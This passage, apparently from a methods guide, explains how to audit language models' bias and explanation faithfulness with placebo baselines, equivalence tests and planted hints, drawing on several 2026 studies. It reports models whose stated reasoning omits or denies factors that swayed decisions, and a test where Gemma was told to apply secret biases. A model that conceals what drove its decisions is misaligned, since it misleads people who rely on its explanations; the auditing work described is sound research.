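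If all 18 descriptions improve a model's accuracy, the shared improvement is more likely to come from having any description of the user, or just a longer prompt, than from a particular nationality or gender. The 2.3-point spread between the highest and lowest improvements better indicates how much the choice of person might matter, though some of that spread will be noise. A description with no demographic content, such as the user's preferred text editor, would be a better placebo than no description.

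### What a missing baseline costs

In medicine, a false finding of gender bias can lead a hospital to fix the wrong problem. Suppose a triage model changes 10% of its answers when the patient's gender changes, so the hospital deletes gender from every message. If a harmless paraphrase also changes 10%, the model will still change some answers when a patient writes "fairly" instead of "somewhat", and it will now lack information that matters for some conditions. The real fault is sensitivity to wording, which affects men and women alike and makes the model's advice unreliable in any borderline case.

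An employer could make a similar mistake with a hiring model. It is easy to add a sentence saying that discrimination is illegal, and doing so worked well on Claude 2.0, but this is a remedy for a model that uses an applicant's race or gender. If the model's decisions instead depend on small differences in how recruiters summarise an interview, the sentence may do little, and two equally qualified applicants could still get different answers. Running each application in several wordings and sending the inconsistent cases to a person would address that problem more directly.

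For a lender, treating a real bias as noise could be just as harmful. If the shift of +1.00 on the larger Llama model were consistent, and white applicants had a 50% chance of approval, the model would approve about 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 731 of 1,000 otherwise identical Black applicants. That disparity would be serious whether it came from race itself or the rarity of the word "white", because the rejected applicants would lose their loans either way. Knowing the cause would help the lender choose a remedy. An audit of lending therefore needs to report both the difference in approval rates and the excess over a placebo.

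Sensitivity to wording can also lead a model to discriminate, because people write differently. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their style edits partly because earlier research had linked such language to underrepresented patients and poorer care. Suppose an uncertain tone changes a model's answers no more often than a paraphrase does, but nearly always towards advising the patient to stay at home. The paraphrase's effects would roughly balance out across patients, but people who habitually write "I think" and "maybe" would be more likely to be told to stay at home each time they asked.

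## What a null result shows

A null result means the data don't show that the target edit shifted the model's answers more than the placebo did. The factor may have no effect, or an effect too small to detect with the number of cases tested. It may also have a real effect that is hidden because the placebo shifted the answers too, for a different reason.

More data can help when a null result comes from having too few cases, but not when the paraphrase baseline has an effect of its own. Suppose a gender swap flips 10% of a model's answers because of the gender, and a paraphrase also flips 10% because it makes patients sound sicker. Testing ten thousand cases would give a very precise estimate of zero for the excess flip rate, even though the model uses gender.

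### Four ways to miss a real effect

In the DiscrimEval retest, no demographic change beat the paraphrase, even though some of the raw shifts were large. One possible reason is that the paraphrases changed the meaning. In a scenario from Tamkin and colleagues, a firm considers hiring an accountant with an "excellent academic background", "glowing references" and "limited experience" of the firm's systems. Changing her race alters one word, so a paraphrase of matching length also changes about one word, and few words in the scenario are neutral. If "glowing references" became "good references", she would be a slightly weaker candidate, and a model could sensibly become less willing to hire her. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases like this make their tests conservative.

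Even a faithful paraphrase can be too disruptive if it changes words that matter more to the decision. "Stellar credentials" and "outstanding credentials" mean the same thing, but a model might be more sensitive to rewording them than to rewording the phrase that gives the applicant's age, race and gender, because credentials are central to a hiring decision and race should not be. The DiscrimEval paraphrases matched the number of tokens changed but not their position. Changing "30-year-old" to "aged 30" would have been a closer match.

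The sample was also small. With 70 scenarios and a threshold of 0.0036, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting an excess only if the excess averages at least 0.42 times its standard deviation across scenarios. Detecting an excess half that size would take about 280 scenarios. Seven profiles had p-values below 0.05 on the larger model, which also hints at an effect. If the five measures were independent, chance would produce about three such profiles, and because the measures overlap, it should produce fewer. But all the profiles share the same reference prompts, so the seven low p-values could still be a coincidence.

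The most serious problem, noted earlier, is that all five measures ignore direction. On Claude 2.0, Tamkin and colleagues found that Black subjects did better than white subjects in almost every type of decision, and a signed test could detect a similar consistency in the Llama models. If the larger model's average shift of +1.00 for Black subjects had a standard deviation of 2 across the 70 scenarios, its standard error would be 0.24, putting the average more than four standard errors from zero. The real spread may be larger, and the average shift under the paraphrase would still have to be subtracted, but a signed test, unlike the published ones, could settle whether race shifts the decisions in a consistent direction.

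*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI hiring decisions, shows that this can happen in practice. It gave models profiles that differed only in the name, which signalled one of six combinations of race and gender. In four of the hiring conditions, the range of scores across the six groups was no wider than repeated calls would produce. But the groups ranked so consistently that randomly shuffling their labels rarely gave as large a difference between the group averages. Profiles with names that signalled a white man scored lowest in all four conditions, and the group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. A test of size alone would have missed this effect, though it is small and, with only five names per group, could come from particular names.

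### Checking that the test can find an effect

A null result is easier to believe if the same test has detected a known effect. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, while matched paraphrases flipped 3% and 0%. All five measures detected the difference in both models. This rules out gross failures, such as a script that never made the swap or software that misread the answers.

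The positive control is a very easy check, though, because its effect is 84 percentage points and the disputed effects are only a few. Suppose that exactly one of the two edits flips the answer in 15 of 100 messages. The excess flip rate then has a standard error of about 4 points. At the threshold Yang and colleagues used for 12 tests, the true excess would have to be roughly 13 points for an 80% chance of detection. The positive control doesn't show whether the test can detect effects smaller than that.

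The negative control increased the patient's age by one year and kept the same question about the patient's sex. It had no clear effect on either model. The 8B model had one borderline p-value, which is unremarkable among five measures. A negative control mainly protects against false positives, so it adds more credibility to a positive finding than to a null result.

A more demanding check is to plant effects of several known sizes and see which ones the analysis recovers. Success on one model may not carry over to another. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. To test the audit, the researchers deliberately trained small models from two families on some of the questions. The audit clearly detected this training in one family but not in the other.

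### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran combines most of these checks. It began with a puzzling result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models requests for charitable financial help under names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white ones. The direction of the bias seemed to depend on the format of the question.

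Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they took 12 profiles from AgentFairBench and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

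The ranking groups included two kinds of placebo. This is how often the models gave all four applications the same rank:

| What differed | Same profile four times | Four profiles of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| Race signalled by the name | 100% | 0% |
| Placebo | 100% (a hobby or neighbourhood) | 0% (names from one race and gender) |

Lukk found that models nearly always split money equally between claimants who differed only in race or gender, and suggested that the models recognised a test for bias. They rarely split it equally when the claimants differed in why they needed help, which seemed to show that the behaviour was specific to race and gender. But the cause of someone's need can be a legitimate reason to treat them differently, so that comparison isn't a placebo. A hobby is much closer to one, and the models also split the money equally every time the claimants differed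 in hobby, so the behaviour may not be specific to race and gender.

An arm in which every answer is a tie between identical applications can't reveal any preference. The ties are therefore not evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference or that it is fair. All the useful evidence about ranking comes from the groups of mixed quality.

The placebo groups also showed that a multiple-choice question was a faulty measure of whether models recognized a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to pick the purpose of a request from a list, the models called 70% of the mixed-quality race comparisons a fairness test, but they also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo groups, which contained no racial comparison. When the models described the purpose in their own words, those figures fell to 2% and 5%, so the list had apparently suggested the answer.

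None of the 36 planned contrasts (three fields, four demographic groups and three formats) was significant after correction. The main test, which Vohra and Ravikiran fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They concede that a reversal as large as the published one fits inside that interval, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

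### What the audit ruled out

To get stronger evidence, Vohra and Ravikiran used *equivalence tests*, which reverse the usual burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, usually the smallest effect that would matter, and tries to rule out effects that large. The *equivalence bound* is the largest effect, in either direction, that the data have not ruled out:

$$\text{bound} = |\text{estimate}| + 1.645 \times \text{standard error}$$

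This is the far end of a 90% confidence interval. If it is smaller than the margin, the test passes at the 5% level.

The bound differs from the *smallest detectable effect*, which describes the test rather than the result. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a true effect of 2.8 standard errors has an 80% chance of being significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. These are their results for the gap between Black and white job applicants:

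| Outcome | Estimate | Smallest detectable effect | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | +0.047 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, first sample (positions) | +0.03 | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Ranking, with extra data (positions) | +0.008 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The first ranking sample couldn't exclude a penalty of the published size, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more groups of four. This narrowed the interval to between a penalty of about 0.036 positions for Black applicants and an advantage of 0.052, which is inside the margin (p = 0.013).

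This is good evidence against a sizeable ranking penalty, with some reservations. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate. Part of the gain in precision also came from changing the statistical model. They were somewhat lucky too, because with a standard error of 0.027, a study would pass this test only about 60% of the time even if the true gap were exactly zero. The bound is also for Black applicants, while the published penalty of 0.067 was for Asian claimants.

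In ranking, the smallest effects the audit could detect were 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage. It did not find a penalty of 0.067 in either, but it could not rule one out.

"Not significant after correction" is a poor summary of the rating result. The 95% interval for hiring runs from +0.002 to +0.092, so it excludes zero before correction, and the equivalence test still passes. The estimate for lending was almost the same (+0.045, from +0.016 to +0.074). The most natural reading is a small advantage for Black applicants, about half the size Lukk reported. The scores in AgentFairBench point in the same direction, although the two audits share some profiles and so aren't independent. For most employers, the most useful null result in the audit is probably the one for yes-or-no hiring decisions, where the estimated gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black applicants, with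 an interval from 0.5 against them to 0.2 in their favour.

The planted effects give a less flattering picture of the ranking test. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of four sizes to the triage rankings and tried to recover them:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

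The estimates track the planted sizes, but the analysis can't distinguish the two smallest from zero, and the disputed penalty is in that range. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models inferred the intended race from the names, which the audit didn't measure.

As a last check, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but their intervals included zero. This weakly supports the idea that the reversal depends on something in those requests. The ranking format may also have contributed, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

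### List order and uneven applications

List order can distort a comparison between groups. In the audit, the first application in a list gained 0.11 rank positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049 standard deviations, although the difference between the two effects is too uncertain to say that position matters more. Vohra and Ravikiran put each race in each position equally often, so list order couldn't favour any group. An audit that always listed the white applicant first could have shown a racial gap larger than 0.067 positions in models with no racial preference.

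They also made a mistake of this kind themselves and reported it in full. To test whether wording matters, they ran reworded versions of the rating instruction on a subset of the hiring applications. Under one rewording, applications with Black names scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than those with white names, a far larger effect than any other in the study. But the schedule that assigned names to this subset had put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 points under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names, so the gap existed before the rewording.

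When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect fell from −0.32 to −0.01. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and again found no effect. Researchers who run a placebo or robustness check on a subset of cases should therefore confirm that the groups are still balanced in that subset.

### Reporting a null

A reader can judge a null from four figures: the noise floor, the smallest detectable effect, the margin and the bound. As an invented example, suppose a researcher swaps the patient's gender in 2,000 messages and measures the change in the share of patients a model sends to a clinic:

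| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Noise floor | Reruns flip 4% of answers and the placebo flips 9%; the gender swap flips 10% |
| Smallest detectable effect | A net shift of 2.5 points |
| Margin, fixed in advance | 3 points |
| Estimate and bound | −0.5 points relative to the placebo; bound of 2.0 points |

She can then write that changing the patient's gender shifted the share sent to a clinic by less than 2 points in either direction, relative to the placebo. That is much more informative than "no significant effect of gender".

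The noise floor has to use the same statistic as the effect. Morla and colleagues compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias. But if the noise follows a bell curve, the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. Almost the entire ratio came from this mismatch. The opposite mismatch, with a floor calculated over more draws than the effect, would hide a real difference.

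The margin should come from the decision at stake, such as how many patients a clinic could wrongly turn away before it would stop using the model. When the aim is to test a published result, the effect size it reported is a reasonable substitute. A researcher who hasn't fixed a margin in advance can still report the bound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, and treats its bounds as effect sizes that the data exclude rather than as proof of equivalence. Bounds are also useful in very large studies, where even trivial effects are statistically significant. For this reason, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, reports the tightest margin its data support.

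If the bound on an effect is larger than any reasonable margin, the researcher should report the result as unresolved. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, distinguishes such results from confirmed nulls. When Qwen3-4B answered in free text, the bound on one suspected effect was 4.5 percentage points either side of zero, which the study calls a confirmed null. In a multiple-choice version with fewer questions, the bound was 15.2 points, and the study lists the result as "unresolved, not confirmed null".

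A bound covers only the quantity it was calculated for. In the clinic example, opposite effects on different patients could still cancel out in the net shift, so the researcher would need a separate bound on the excess flip rate. Both bounds would also depend on the placebo, so she should publish examples of the placebo edits for readers to check.

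## Testing whether a reason the model cites drove its decision

Language models often give reasons for their decisions. Researchers call such an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the decision. To test this with counterfactual prompting, a researcher edits a *cited factor*, meaning a consideration that the model names as a reason, and separately edits a factor the model doesn't mention. If the explanation is faithful, only the first edit should change the decision.

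Yang and colleagues argue that this check needs a baseline as much as a test for bias does. Suppose any rewording flips 15% of a model's answers. Deleting a cited factor will then flip about 15% even if the model never used it, and so will changing an uncited factor that the model ignored. Without a baseline, the first result would make the explanation look faithful, and the second would make it look dishonest.

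### An invented case: one dose, two patients

A hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. A researcher gives a model 100 such cases, and in each one it picks a patient and explains why. It always cites the patients' chances of recovery and the number of people who depend on them, and it never mentions their ages or home towns. She then paraphrases each case, which changes 15 of the 100 decisions. She also makes four target edits of about the same length as the paraphrase:

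| | Clearly above the noise floor of 15 | Not clearly above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Altering the chance of recovery: 47 | Removing the dependants: 18 |
| Uncited | Altering the age: 34 | Altering the home town: 14 |

Without the paraphrases, she might have reported that dependants decided 18 cases, as the model claimed, and that home towns decided 14 without the model saying so. Neither result stands out when compared with the paraphrases. Suppose ten cases flip both when she removes the dependants and when she paraphrases. Another eight then flip only when she removes the dependants and five only when she paraphrases, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29 in a paired test). With the same overlap, 24 cases flip only when she alters the age and five only when she paraphrases (p = 0.0003).

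The result for age shows that the explanations leave out something that affects the decisions, but the test can't distinguish concealment from an incomplete account. Age might be a defensible reason, since a younger patient may gain more years of life. But a doctor who relies on the explanation can't object to the use of age if the explanation doesn't mention it.

The researcher should also check what else the new age changed. If a 34-year-old patient with a baby becomes 71, the model may be reacting to the unlikely combination rather than to the age itself. Repeating the edit on patients without children would help rule this out. The researcher also can't conclude from the figures for flipped decisions (34 and 18) that age matters more than dependants in general, because changing the age by five years might have flipped far fewer decisions than changing it by 37.

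For dependants, the data don't show that the stated reason affected decisions more than rewording did. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +10, so the model may still give dependants some weight.

### A reason can count without being decisive

A cited reason can influence a model even if removing it doesn't change the decision, because the other reasons may be sufficient. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery adds 1.5 to the log-odds that the model picks her, her time on the waiting list adds 0.8, and her dependants add 0.6. The total is 2.9, which gives her a probability of 0.95. Removing her dependants lowers the total to 2.3, or a probability of 0.91, and removing her chance of recovery lowers it to 1.4, or 0.80. The model still picks her whichever single reason is removed, so counting only changed decisions would wrongly suggest that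 none of the three reasons mattered.

The researcher can instead measure the change in log-odds and compare it with the change a paraphrase produces. She can also use cases in which the other considerations are evenly balanced. Removing the dependants there would lower the probability from 0.65 to 0.50, and many more decisions would flip.

Log-odds are not enough if the model treats either of two reasons as sufficient by itself, because removing one reason then changes almost nothing, while removing both changes a great deal. To detect this, the researcher needs four versions of each case: one with both reasons, one with each reason alone, and one with neither. The version with neither changes more of the text, so its placebo needs to be a longer paraphrase.

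A model may also cite a factor in only some of its explanations. Suppose the model had cited dependants in 40 of the 100 cases, and the same 18 and 15 flips were distributed like this:

| Explanation | Cases | Flips without the dependants | Flips under the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites dependants | 40 | 12 (30%) | 6 (15%) |
| Doesn't cite them | 60 | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the factor now seems to matter where the model says it does. That would support the explanations, although 40 cases are too few to be sure. The researcher should therefore calculate the excess separately for the cases where the model cites the factor.

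The reasons a model cites also vary from run to run. Given the same prompt, it may mention dependants in one explanation and leave them out of the next. Running each original prompt several times shows how often the model cites the factor, which is more informative than checking a single explanation.

### Planted hints and chance switches

Researchers rarely know in advance which factors influence a model's decision, so many of them plant one. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint when the answer changes to B. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, credit Miles Turpin and colleagues with drawing wide attention to unfaithful reasoning in 2023, when they showed that models interpret evidence selectively to reach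 conclusions that seem settled in advance.

Some studies score only the cases in which the model switched its answer to the hinted option. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, list a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as an example. This method has to allow for chance, because an answer that would have switched anyway sometimes switches to the hinted option, and the model then has no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

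Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance, and switches to the other options show roughly how many. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to each of 200 four-option questions, always pointing to an option the model didn't originally choose. Afterwards, 30 answers have switched to the hinted option and 20 to one of the two remaining options. If chance switches are spread evenly, each option attracts about ten, so about ten of the 30 switches to the hinted option happened by chance and the hint caused the other 20.

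Now suppose the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 15 of the 30 cases. The raw faithfulness score is 15/30, or 50%. Measured against the 20 switches that the hint probably caused, it is 75%. In general, with *k* options, *H* switches to the hinted option, *O* switches to the others and *A* acknowledgements, the corrected score is

$$\frac{A}{H - O/(k-2)}$$

The correction matters most when the hint is weak, because a larger share of the switches then happen by chance. It is only approximate, because chance switches will go disproportionately to the model's second choice, and the hint may draw some answers away from the other options, which makes chance switches look rarer than they are. A more direct method is to add a placebo sentence that names no answer, such as "A Stanford professor wrote this question", and count the switches to each option.

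Hase and Potts use only questions with two options, so every switch is either towards the hint or away from it. This makes each switch easier to interpret, but it rules out the correction, because there is no third option for chance switches to land on. They mostly have the model choose its most probable token at each step, but this doesn't remove the model's sensitivity to an added sentence.

One set of hints changed GPT-OSS-120B's answers to MMLU questions 35% of the time, and a second set changed them 16% of the time. If adding any sentence at all would have changed 4% of the answers, that effect would account for about a ninth of the changes under the first set and a quarter of those under the second.

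Chance switches could also affect training. Hase and Potts train models to write reasoning from which another model can predict how the answer would change without the hint. If the reasoning fails this test, they have the model rewrite it to state that the hint influenced the answer. Whenever an answer switched by chance, this rewriting would teach the model to report an influence that didn't exist. The training improved how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer, by about 35 points on a scale that penalises both missed influence and false alarms. On less artificial edits, such as asking the same question about a different substance, it improved predictions by only 2 points.

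The choice of which answers to score can also bias the result. Pan and Pan test faithfulness by editing a step in an arithmetic problem and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should. A program computes the right answer to the edited problem, so they can score every case, including those the model originally got wrong. When they scored only the cases it originally got right, as some studies do, GLM-5.3's faithfulness score rose by 7.4 percentage points, and the scores of the three other models they tested also rose.

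If *C* is 1 when the original answer is correct and *A* is now 1 when the model responds properly to the edit, the rise is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly and responds properly to the edit in 54 of those 60 and in 24 of the other 40. Its score is 78% over all the problems and 90% over the correctly answered ones. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.60 gives the 12-point difference. Easy problems probably explain part of such a gap, since models tend to be better at both answering them and responding to edits in them. In the GLM-5.3 results, differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of the gap there.

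### Searching for influences that models don't mention

A planted hint tests one known influence. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated system that searches ordinary applications for influences the model doesn't cite:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or tone.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
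3. A judge model inspects samples of these pairs and rejects factors whose versions differ in other relevant ways. It rejected 235 of 556.
4. The model under test reasons about each version and makes a decision.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification. The system drops any factor cited in more than 30% of responses, either to the original applications or to pairs in which the decision changed.
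6. McNemar's test checks whether significantly more of the changed decisions favour one version than the other.

The system first tests each factor on about 200 applications, then doubles the number at each stage. To account for this repeated testing, the significance threshold starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of factors. The system also drops factors that are very unlikely to reach significance. Together, these rules reduce the computation by about a third.

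Arcuschin and colleagues applied the system to 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The system flagged 52 influences that the models had not cited, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minority groups. The system also found influences that earlier audits had not tested for, including preferences for Spanish speakers in hiring and formal writing in loan applications.

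Factors that the models did cite could have much larger effects. In one hiring test, living near the workplace raised acceptance by 20 points, and it appeared in the reasoning every time.

As a positive control, the researchers also instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones.

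### What the search does without a placebo

*Biases in the Blind Spot* uses no paraphrase or other placebo in its main tests. These tests are less vulnerable to noise than a flip rate because McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction. Chance flips should go both ways about equally often, so they can make a bias harder to detect but will rarely look like one. However, if a side effect of the editing consistently favours one version, the flips it causes would not cancel out.

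A robustness check suggests that this is a real concern. Arcuschin and colleagues had the editing model write new versions of the job applications three times and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. They used four factors that the system had reported as uncited influences and five that it hadn't. The table gives the average rise in acceptance, in percentage points, when the application promoted the factor:

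| Reported as an uncited influence | Rise | Not significant in the main tests | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black race | 2.2 | Willingness to relocate | 2.8 |
| Spanish ability | 1.6 | Equipment skills | 2.3 |
| Female gender | 1.4 | Professional email address | 2.0 |
| Female gender identity | 1.4 | Microsoft Office skills | 1.8 |
| | | Education level | 1.4 |

All 27 effects were positive, and the factors the system had not reported had slightly larger effects on average. Some of the factors are qualifications for the job, so a small rise is reasonable. But adding almost any agreeable detail to a résumé might also raise its score by a point or two. Adding a placebo detail with no bearing on the job would show how much to subtract from each effect.

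The main results contain a partial answer for gender and race. Because the system proposes factors automatically, it sometimes tested the same one in both directions. In hiring, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate was 3.0 points lower when the promoted version was male and 2.9 points higher when it was female. A general advantage for the promoted version can't explain both results. The system didn't test fluent English or formal writing in both directions, so the evidence that they themselves affect decisions is weaker.

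Arcuschin and colleagues ran something close to a matched placebo for Spanish fluency by adding fluency in other languages instead. In four models, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German changed it by −2.5 to +2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. The researchers suggest that the models are responding partly to ethnicity or culture rather than to language skills. However, each comparison used only 200 résumés, and none of these effects passed the full set of tests. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model with an uncited preference for Spanish in the main results.

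Noise is a bigger problem for the individual examples. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a university applicant with top grades and a modest test score of 1130. When the applicant was named Christopher Taylor, the model rejected him, calling the score "a significant hurdle". When the applicant was named Christina Taylor, it admitted her for her "truly impressive" entrepreneurial spirit and played down the same score. The pair looks like a clear case of gender bias, with the test score used as an excuse.

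Gemini's totals are good evidence that it slightly favoured women overall, but weak evidence that gender decided the Taylor case. The published effect of 4.3 points over 1,290 applications, with a p-value of 0.00012, implies that Gemini admitted only the female version in roughly 130 cases and only the male version in roughly 75. If chance changes the decision equally often in both directions, more than half of those 130 cases could have happened without any influence from gender.

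The same arithmetic undermines the 30% limit on citations. Only about 55 of those 205 flips, or 27%, exceed what chance would produce. A model that cited gender in all 55 of those pairs and in no others would still fall below the limit, and the system would report its bias as uncited. Gemini's citation rate was 10.9%, so it probably left gender out in many cases where it mattered, but the shortfall should be measured from about 27% rather than 100%. The 27% estimate is rough because gender and chance can both contribute to the same flip in a close case.

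Arcuschin and colleagues also count a denial as a citation. If a model writes that an applicant's religion is "not a factor" and is then influenced by it, their system may classify the influence as openly cited, even though the explanation is false and not just incomplete. This affects Grok 4.1 Fast most, because it often noted loan applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant. The researchers acknowledge that their filter excluded such cases too readily. Grok's low number of reported biases is therefore only partial evidence of its openness.

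### A 50-point threshold instead of a noise floor

Another way to keep chance out of the results is to count only very large effects. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users and tries to explain it. An investigating model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and the tested model answers each version 30 times. An edit counts as effective if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. The researchers leave out edits that fall in between.

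In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds "min" to a random number below "max", so the inputs 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 answers.

Renaming the inputs "upper" and "lower" served as a placebo because it changed the same words in the same places but still suggested a range. Gemma kept making the mistake with these names, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This comparison is much better evidence than the first edit alone because it shows that the meaning of the names matters, not just the fact that they changed.

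The wide gap deals well with sampling noise. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, two sets of 30 answers will differ by 50 points or more only about once in 7,500 comparisons. With ten answers per version, which Karvonen and colleagues used for their training data, this happens about once in 24 comparisons. The lower limit is less reliable. Even with 30 answers, an edit that really changes the rate by 30 points will appear to change it by 15 or less about one time in nine.

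The gap doesn't measure wording sensitivity. If a behaviour depends on the exact phrasing of a prompt, a harmless rewording could also change its rate by 50 points. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a character in a generated story whose name changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. To deal with this, they use a judge model to remove explanations that are too vague and another check to remove edits that change several things at once. They also have an agent redo each edit from a short description, so that the wording can differ, and about 90% of the results hold up. This shows that an effect survives different wordings of the target edit, but not how far a meaning-preserving edit would have moved the answers.

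With a measured floor, we can answer that question and detect much smaller effects. None of the 52 influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot* changed acceptance by more than 6 points, so CHIVE's limits would class them all as ineffective if applied to the overall rates. An employer can't ignore a 5-point preference just because it falls below a threshold. But the two figures measure different things, because CHIVE reruns a single prompt while the bias search averages over many applicants. An average effect of 5 points could come from a 5-point shift in every case, or from a 50-point shift in one case in ten and none in the rest.

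The gap is more useful for testing methods of explaining models, which is why Karvonen and colleagues built it. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a model's answer and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would be effective. Three tools that translate the model's internal activity into words or labelled features didn't improve Claude's predictions. One reason may be that the tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. One tool produced such a statement for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

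The researchers also trained models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on hint tests that weren't part of the training, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models were drawing on private knowledge of how they reach their answers. The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations. On new cases, these explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong.

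One of the hint tests, on moral judgements, used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The user added an opinion such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". The trained models became better at predicting whether removing the opinion would change their verdict. Questions of blame are often close, so the verdicts flip easily, and a noise floor measured on exam questions could be too low for them. Paraphrasing the same posts, with the user's opinion left intact, would give a better estimate.

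Repeated runs and paraphrases together can also show what mattered in a single moral decision. In the scarce drug example, suppose the model picks one patient in 27 of 30 runs. With each of five careful paraphrases of her case, it still picks her in 25 to 29 of 30 runs, but when the researcher raises her age by ten years, it picks her in only six. The model's explanation never mentions age. The researcher can then say with some confidence that age helped decide this patient's case, which a single changed answer could not have shown.
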